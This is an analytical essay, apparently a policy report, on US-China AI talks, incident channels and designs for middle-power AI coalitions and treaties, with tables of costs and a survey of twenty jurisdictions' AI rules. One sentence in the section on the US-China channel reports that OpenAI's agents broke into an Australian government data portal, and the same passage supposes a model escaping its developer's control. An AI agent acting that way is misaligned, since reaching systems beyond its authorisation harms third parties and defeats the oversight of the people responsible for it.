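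Han Dorussen and Hugh Ward studied ties through third parties in *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Kantian Peace* (2008). Two states that share no organisation may each share several with a third, which can pass on information or step in when they quarrel. Dorussen and Ward added a measure of these indirect links to a model of pairs of states like the one Russett and colleagues had used. Pairs with stronger indirect links had fewer disputes. The data show that these links existed but not whether anyone used them to communicate, and well-connected pairs may be peaceful for other reasons.

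### Friendly states join more organisations together

As with alliances, states choose which organisations to join, and those that get on well join more of them together. This selection problem affects all four studies.

Suppose there are 100 friendly pairs of states and 100 hostile ones. Each year a friendly pair has a 1% chance of a dispute and a hostile pair has a 10% chance, whatever organisations they belong to.

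| | Friendly pairs | Hostile pairs | Expected disputes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share many organisations | 80 | 20 | 2.8 |
| Share few organisations | 20 | 80 | 8.2 |

The pairs that share many organisations have about a third as many disputes, although membership has no effect. A researcher who compared only the hostile pairs with each other would see that membership has no effect, but nobody can observe hostility directly. Researchers use substitutes such as alliances and trade, which miss part of what governments think of each other.

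The bias could also run the other way, because rivals sometimes join an organisation when they share a dangerous problem. Comparing members with non-members would then make the organisation look less useful than it is. Davis found that politically aligned states are more likely to belong to the same economic bodies, which suggests that friendship usually drives membership in that field. Russett and colleagues accepted that peace encourages states to join organisations, just as membership encourages peace.

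Comparing the same two states before and after they join an organization avoids some of these problems, but states rarely join at random times, as the Soviet Union's late entry into Intelsat shows.

### What the studies imply for AI coalitions

The United States and China already share dozens of organisations, including the UN, the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. Even if each extra membership helps as much as the 1998 study suggests, one more would change little. Researchers usually count only bodies with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat, so the data don't cover bilateral dialogues and probably wouldn't cover Pax Silica either.

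Boehmer and colleagues' results are more useful but less encouraging. WAICO has a secretariat but no compulsory arbitration or security mandate, and the founders of other AI coalitions have often left out both to make joining easier.

Standing could matter if a coalition led by one power ever invited the other. Beijing would have little reason to accept a junior place in an American coalition, and Washington would have just as little reason to accept one in a Chinese coalition. Expelling Kazakhstan from Pax Silica would barely affect the total of indirect ties between the two powers, because they have so many other partners in common. It would matter more within AI, where few governments take part in both sides' plans.

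The studies also measure threats and uses of force, but most of the AI rivalry takes place through export controls and investment rules. A coalition could make a clash near Taiwan less likely without changing the contest over chips.

### Direct talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that little further cooperation followed until 2026.

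In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. Scott Bessent said the two countries wanted a protocol that would, among other things, keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Non-state actors with such models would be a danger to both countries. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere of the dialogue.

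The officials held the first AI session in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), from Taiwan's United Daily News, reports that Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. Linking the dialogue to trade gives it senior leaders who meet often, but a quarrel about tariffs could interrupt it.

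On 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who thought working-level contacts could help keep the relationship stable for longer. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the American term "super intelligence", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese announcement did not use it.

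| Commitment | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI dialogue | One session in September and another scheduled for 27 November |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September, with no public definition of an incident |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Still unfinished |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Described by Bessent, with no written text |

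Neither government appears to have published results from the November session by early December. Before the session, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

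The incident channel needs more detail before anyone can rely on it. The Straits Times quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer at each end. 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, raised similar questions in early October in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It called for the two governments to agree on what counts as a major risk, which events they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to report. It also reported a suggestion from Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, that California could build trust and test a framework first if the federal government moved slowly.

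Definitions matter even more for the military pledge. The Straits Times reports that Bessent described it in two ways in one interview on 20 November. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. An autonomous drone strike in a small operation would break the broader promise but perhaps not the narrower one.

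VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the pledge. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but mentions no agreement about armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on machines' recommendations. Bessent may have described the conversation accurately, but without a written text, neither side has much to cite if the other breaks the promise.

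Contacts between the two armed forces have gone further. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Disagreement within the American government has slowed the memorandum.

The talks have not stopped the contest over chips. The American rules of 16 November restrict China's use of rented overseas data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected these centres to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. China's commerce ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended a pause on its export limits for gallium, germanium and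 antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need.

The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* attributes this restraint mostly to the trade truce and Xi's wish for calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and also mentions his personal relationship with Trump. The AI dialogue was at most a small part of the reason.

### Do the two powers need an open coalition to talk?

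The United States and China do not need a shared coalition to talk. All the commitments in the table above came from bilateral meetings, and a crisis channel works better with two officials who can make decisions than with representatives of 193 states. Small meetings also make it easier to discuss accidents that neither side wants to publicise. Asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the UN the main channel and talks with Washington an important pathway, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

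Bilateral talks are easy to break off. In August 2022 China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military meetings because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Both countries still sent delegations to the UN climate conference that November, and their leaders agreed that month to resume the bilateral climate talks. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. A wider body would give officials somewhere to meet if the AI dialogue were suspended too, though it could not make them share anything.

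Other countries also have an interest in what the United States and China discuss. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into an Australian government data portal. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have warned Australia. A model that escapes its developer's control could easily cause damage in a third country first. A coalition could extend the duty to report incidents so that every affected government is told.

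The two approaches may work best in sequence, as with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which began as identical American and Soviet drafts. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a definition of an AI incident, a larger coalition could adopt it without negotiating one among all its members. But the two governments might choose a definition that suited them and left out harms that mattered more to everyone else.

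### Do institutions only reflect power?

Realists, who hold that states compete for security because no higher authority protects them, doubt that shared membership matters much. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994–95), the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power. Great powers create institutions and follow the rules when doing so serves their interests, so the rules have little effect of their own. States also care about who gains more, so they are reluctant to accept even a profitable deal if it would strengthen a rival.

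Recent events give realists some support. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve AI talks, which suggests the talks depend on the balance of power and might end if that balance shifts. Bessent said the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military pledge, while Washington kept tightening its chip limits. A realist would conclude that the two governments agree only where they give up nothing by agreeing.

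Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin replied to Mearsheimer in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). They accepted that power and interests shape institutions, but asked why governments would put so much effort into institutions that made no difference. They argued that institutions supply information and make agreements easier to negotiate and promises more credible. They added that this information can even reduce worries about who gains more, because members can see how the gains are divided. Mearsheimer answered in *A Realist Reply* (1995) that they had little evidence of institutions changing what states do about war and peace.

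Statistical studies since then have partly filled that gap, but selection bias keeps them from settling the argument. Cases where a government does something it would rather avoid are better evidence. China's partial retreat on patent orders after it lost a WTO appeal is one such case, though the stakes were commercial. For AI, a comparable case would be a government using the incident channel to report an embarrassing failure that the other side had not discovered.

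## Can states other than the United States and China build a coalition that both accept?

Other states could probably build a coalition that both the United States and China would accept if it tested AI models, collected accident reports or published modest models of its own. If it tried to build the most capable AI itself, or to stop anyone else from building it, at least one of the two powers would oppose it. A power can accept a coalition without joining it, as long as it does not punish the states that do.

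Most of the proposals concern "middle powers", which in this debate means states with significant economic or diplomatic influence but no company at the frontier of AI development. Examples include Japan, Brazil and the European Union.

### What middle powers could withhold

Middle powers supply many of the things that American and Chinese AI companies need. The effects and costs in this table are rough judgements.

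| Asset | Main holders | Effect of withholding it | Cost to the holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines and memory chips | Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea | Severe, though slow to reach existing data centres | Lost exports and probable American retaliation |
| Minerals | Australia, Canada, Indonesia, Kazakhstan | Moderate, because China does much of the refining | Lost mining income |
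| Electricity and building sites | Norway, Canada, Australia | Small, because companies can build elsewhere | Lost investment |
| Factory data | Japan, Germany, South Korea | Gradual, mostly in robotics | Slower progress for their own manufacturers |
| Government purchasing | European Union, Japan, South Korea | Moderate | Dearer or weaker products |
| UN votes | Most UN members | Little, because either power can ignore the result | Almost none |

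The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. *The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, argues that this monopoly has given Europe almost no influence and has attracted more American pressure, because Washington can retaliate through security, finance and trade. The machines also contain American technology, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that US export rules cover some equipment made abroad for that reason. A Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips that American firms design, so the Netherlands would have to stop supplying Taiwan to deprive those firms of chips.

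Several countries acting together would be harder to punish but easy to split. Suppose three countries can win better access to American AI only if all three hold back exports. Each loses 4 by holding back exports and gains 6 from the better access, so each ends up 2 better off. The United States can break the coalition by offering any one of them slightly more than 2 to drop out, and the other two then lose 4 each and gain nothing.

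Using public purchasing power is less provocative. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, or 13.6% of GDP. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea reserve a fixed share of their purchases in fields such as power grids and telecoms for suppliers that meet common security rules, and open their tenders to each other's companies. Trade law limits how far they could favour their own firms, though it has exceptions for security.

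### Five designs

| Design | Who could join | Who pays | Who decides | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory on CERN's rules | States that every member accepts | Members, roughly by national income | One vote per state | Published research |
| Developer on Intelsat's model | Nine founders, then any state or very large company that buys a share | Shareholders | Governments, by size of shareholding | Advanced AI under joint control |
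| Public AI | Laboratories, cloud providers and governments | Whoever contributes | No central authority so far | Free, open models |
| Joint frontier laboratory | Liberal democracies | Mostly their treasuries | The laboratory's leaders, with an envoy from each government | A model equal to the best American ones |
| Restraint treaty | Any state, including the two powers | Each member bears its own losses | Limits and penalties fixed in advance | A halt to superintelligence |

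### A laboratory modelled on CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. They included West Germany, less than ten years after the war, and Yugoslavia, which was communist but outside the Soviet bloc. CERN's convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results.

The Soviet Union and its allies set up their own institute at Dubna, near Moscow, in 1956. CERN and Dubna exchanged scientists, and from 1967 CERN took part in experiments at a large Soviet accelerator. But none of the Soviet Union's European allies joined CERN until Poland did in 1991. During the Cold War, CERN worked with communist countries mostly through joint experiments and visits. Yugoslavia was the only communist state that had a vote at CERN in that period.

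Russia later became an observer at CERN. After the invasion of Ukraine, CERN's members suspended that status in March 2022 and let their cooperation agreement with Russia expire at the end of November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost access to CERN. CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, which annoyed Ukraine. The cooperation had survived the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, but keeping out military work did not protect it from the war in Ukraine.

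American and Chinese physicists both work on CERN's experiments, though neither country is a member, so both powers have accepted a large laboratory that they do not control. An AI laboratory would find it harder to gain the same acceptance. The discovery of a new particle has no immediate military use, whereas an army could download a published AI model and adapt it. If the laboratory kept its best models secret to prevent this, it would lose the openness that made CERN acceptable to rivals.

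CERN is also cheap by AI standards. Its members contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, a little more than the $1.25 billion that Anthropic pays each month to rent a single computing cluster. When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced plans for AI "gigafactories" in February 2025, she compared them to CERN. In July 2026 the Commission opened the tender for up to seven of these large computing centres, offering up to €10 billion of public money and hoping for €20 billion from investors. The centres would give European researchers and companies computing power, but have no joint research programme like CERN's.

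### A jointly owned developer modelled on Intelsat

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, offers the satellite organisation as a precedent to consider alongside CERN, not as a clearly better one. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially any economically useful mental work as well as people can. Intelsat sold a commercial service but also mattered strategically, as advanced AI would. Forethought points out that the United States could have built the satellites alone but chose to work with partners, largely to win over developing countries.

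Forethought's follow-up, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), fills in the details but warns that many are surely wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Middle powers would first form a coalition and then bargain as a group with the United States.

| Shareholder | Share |
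|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| All countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves | 10% |
| For sale to other governments and companies | 23% |

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, and the other eight founders could never pass anything against its wishes. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore have to persuade five of the other eight, and any four of the eight could block it.

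The partners would also have physical safeguards in case the United States tried to take over. Half of the data centres would be outside America, and the leaders of every founding member could shut down any of them. The project would encrypt its models and split the files among the founders, so no country could run one without the agreement of five others.

Members would have to ban frontier training outside the project. Countries that stayed out but stopped such training would get cheap, restricted access to the models, and other non-members would lose all AI-related trade with members.

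China could join, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. But Beijing would have to close its own frontier programmes in return for a minority stake. Even if it bought every share for sale, it would hold 23%, too little to block a major decision, and it would have no shutdown switch. The Soviet Union turned down Intelsat, which would have required it to give up much less. This design might suit the United States and its allies, but it gives China almost no reason to accept.

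### Public models and shared computers

The public AI proposal already has a working example. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with open weights, training data and code, in September 2025. Taylor and Tan's *Public AI is the new multilateralism* describes how organisations in several countries donated computing power so that anyone could use Apertus online. The non-profit Public AI Inference Utility runs the service, which might send a question to a supercomputer in Switzerland or Australia, a public AI programme in Singapore, or a commercial provider in Austria or Norway.

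No government had to sign a treaty, and no contributor can take Apertus away from the others. But the partners share the work of running a finished model, which is much cheaper than training one. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was well behind the best commercial models when it came out.

Taylor and Tan, who work on public AI, want governments to go further and create an "Airbus for AI", named after the aircraft maker that European states built in the 1970s to compete with Boeing. A joint laboratory would train a family of open base models. National laboratories and companies such as France's Mistral could then shift up to 70% of their spending on base-model training to adapting the shared models for particular uses.

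Europe has also seen this kind of project fail. Gaia-X, a plan for shared cloud computing, never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. Brookings contrasts it with Airbus, which had capital, binding orders and one company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X had a standards association, little money and no product that any single party had to deliver.

### What a frontier laboratory would cost

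In June 2026 a US export-control order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until officials lifted the order. In response, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimated in *The Moonshot* (2026) what a group of democracies would have to spend over four years to build a model as good as the best American ones.

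| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Keeping voters on side, for example with cheaper electricity | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Renting computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Electricity, power plants and grid connections | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht rounds this to $500 billion, or $125 billion a year, and is confident only of the order of magnitude. He thinks the most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia, and the annual amount would be roughly half a percent of their combined GDP. Five American technology companies expect capital spending of more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, though much of that is for serving customers the joint laboratory would not have.

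Current European plans are far smaller. The €30 billion for the gigafactories is about $35 billion, or 7% of Leicht's total, and would cover Anthropic's rent on that one cluster for 28 months.

Delay would raise the cost. Carnegie Endowment researchers estimate that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Leicht's laboratory would need five to six gigawatts, so at the same rate a year's delay would cost at least $25 billion. He told 80,000 Hours, a research and careers organisation, that starting six months later would raise the price by at least $100 billion, because chips would get scarcer and American developers would pull further ahead.

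The members would have to irrevocably commit most of their money at the start, so that Washington could not tempt them away one at a time. They would still need about three million of Nvidia's advanced chips. If the United States blocked the sale, they would threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials. Leicht calls this a "coercion shield" and considers it very risky. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join for now, because each hopes to get better terms from Washington on its own. Without South Korea, the coalition would lose much of its control over the supply of memory chips.

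He does not expect any of this to happen and presents the budget partly as a test of whether governments that talk about "sovereign AI" mean it.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Other proposals call for middle powers to prevent the most dangerous AI instead of building it. Superintelligence usually means AI much smarter than people at every mental task, and some researchers think it could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, from the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, examines what other states could do if neither power agreed.

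Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. The treaty would define forbidden kinds of research and set a penalty for each. As a country went further with such research, all members would together escalate from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could treat the research as an imminent attack and claim a right to self-defence.

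None of this would start until the signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so that the first to sign would not face a superpower alone. The population condition is harder to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia easily pass the GDP test, but they have less than a tenth of the world's people. They would need India, or about four countries the size of Indonesia or Brazil, and governments in these countries mostly want more AI.

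The plan depends on members cutting off, possibly for years, suppliers that their own companies rely on. It could work if several governments came to believe that superintelligence was close and likely to kill their citizens. Otherwise, each member would have a strong reason to leave, and even according to the proposal, sanctions might fail once a superpower thought it was about to win.

### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

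Middle powers need compatible rules before they can act together on AI governance. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) checked how compatible their rules are. The sample is the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

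Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents, but left out defence and national security. When a full search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each place.

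| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Laws, guidelines, strategies and bills in scope | 101 |
| Provisions found | 382 |
| Provisions in binding law | 85, of which the EU has 26 and Brazil 18 |
| Jurisdictions with something in all four areas | 11 |
| Jurisdictions with no binding provision of their own | 10 |
| Incident-reporting provisions | 27 |
| Reporting provisions with both a deadline and a penalty | 3 |

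The jurisdictions have mostly the same concerns, but few require anything of the companies that build the models. The United Kingdom has twelve binding provisions, none of which applies to model developers. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to test a model or report a serious incident. Eleven jurisdictions have set up an AI safety institute or something similar, but none of these bodies can enforce its findings.

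Even the two strictest systems cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls under the EU's strictest rules but outside South Korea's.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that these jurisdictions have no shared mechanism for pooling their influence. As practical first steps, they suggest that a country with no power over developers could record incidents and pass them to the EU's AI Office, which can demand information from companies and restrict a model's sale. Several governments could also ask suppliers for the same evidence when they buy AI systems.

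The counts reflect written law. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat a ministry's guidance as an order, so Japan's lack of binding provisions makes its regulation look weaker than it is. The researchers also took their categories partly from EU law, which helps the EU score well.

### Do middle powers overrate their influence?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, from January 2026, Leicht argues that no outside coalition can steer how American or Chinese companies develop AI, and that people who work on AI safety have encouraged middle powers to believe otherwise. The EU has repeatedly delayed its AI Act, and a company that found the rules too burdensome could ask the US government to intervene. The UN has no power over an issue when a major power objects. Leicht argues that foreign rules could change American technology in the past because few politicians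 were paying attention, which is no longer the case.

He also thinks the attempt does harm, because American opponents can dismiss any safety rule as European, and governments stop listening to advisers who want them to use their bargaining power for a global cause. He calls cutting off chip supplies "economically suicidal", though he can imagine desperate governments trying it.

Leicht wants middle powers to protect themselves against misuse and get good at using AI. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) makes the same case for adoption. To secure access to American models, Leicht mainly proposes a trade. A country that can build a large data centre within one or two years would let an American developer use it, and the developer would promise to sell its models there on the same terms as at home. The developer would then have its own reasons to lobby Washington against cutting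 that country off.

guywj accepts most of this but thinks Leicht gives up on joint bargaining too early, since no group of middle powers has seriously tried it. They could pool their strong points and demand access to American models first. If that failed, they would have lost little, and if it held together, they could use the same coalition for a joint laboratory later. This is sensible about cost. But American offers to individual members could break up the cheap version just as easily, as guywj admits.

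*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion* also argues that these countries should turn to China if the United States refuses them adequate access. Threatening to do so might get them a better American offer, but it would also confirm American suspicions about any independent coalition. Japan or South Korea could hardly carry out the threat while American troops defend them.

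Schwab and colleagues reply that most of the government provisions they found already deal with how people use AI rather than how companies build it, so middle powers have largely made the change that Leicht recommends.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a company can satisfy a foreign rule with paperwork. If it can, it will write an extra report for Europe and sell the same model everywhere, and the rule will change little. If the rule requires a safeguard inside the model, the company may find it cheaper to build that safeguard into every copy, which would also benefit users elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite researchers on both sides. Leicht thinks the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for these models works well, but doubts that the EU would enforce it against a determined American company.

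### How each power would probably respond

Washington's response would depend on how seriously it took the project. Brookings expects that the United States could meet even a careful industrial coalition with conditions on chip exports, tariffs on semiconductors or pressure through security ties. The draft American letter on Pax Silica objected to "duplicative initiatives" without naming China, so officials could apply the objection to a group with no Chinese involvement. Leicht thinks Americans would at first ignore a joint laboratory, expecting it to fail, and oppose it as it began to succeed.

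American officials would react faster to Chinese involvement. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, cited a Wired report that the June order came partly because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company access to its Mythos model. American officials alleged that the company had ties to China. If a coalition included Chinese laboratories, its other members could therefore lose access to American models.

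China has less reason to oppose a middle-power coalition, because it benefits from anything that makes other countries less dependent on American AI. It lets WAICO's members join other bodies, and it joined the WTO's interim appeal arrangement on equal terms with small states. It would probably welcome open models like Apertus, which its own companies could use.

China might retaliate against purchasing rules that shut out its suppliers. Brookings wants middle powers to favour suppliers they trust in robotics, and China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. When the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in autumn 2025, China blocked exports of the company's chips from its Chinese factories. European carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its control order within weeks.

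| Project | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Open public models | Would probably tolerate them while they lag behind | Would probably welcome them |
| Shared testing and incident reports | Would tolerate them if voluntary | Would tolerate them if the tests treated its models fairly |
| Joint purchasing | Would object if it lost sales | Would retaliate if it were shut out |
| Joint frontier laboratory | Would resist once it looked likely to succeed | Might welcome a rival to American companies, but not another military competitor |
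| Restraint treaty with sanctions | Would oppose it | Would oppose it |

Shared testing is the most useful project that both might accept. Neither power signed the Paris Call, which promises something similar, but the US treasury secretary took part in the meeting that launched it. A testing coalition would have trouble treating the two sides equally. Its members could download the leading Chinese models and test them without permission. The best American models are closed, so their developers, and perhaps the US government, would decide how much access the testers got.
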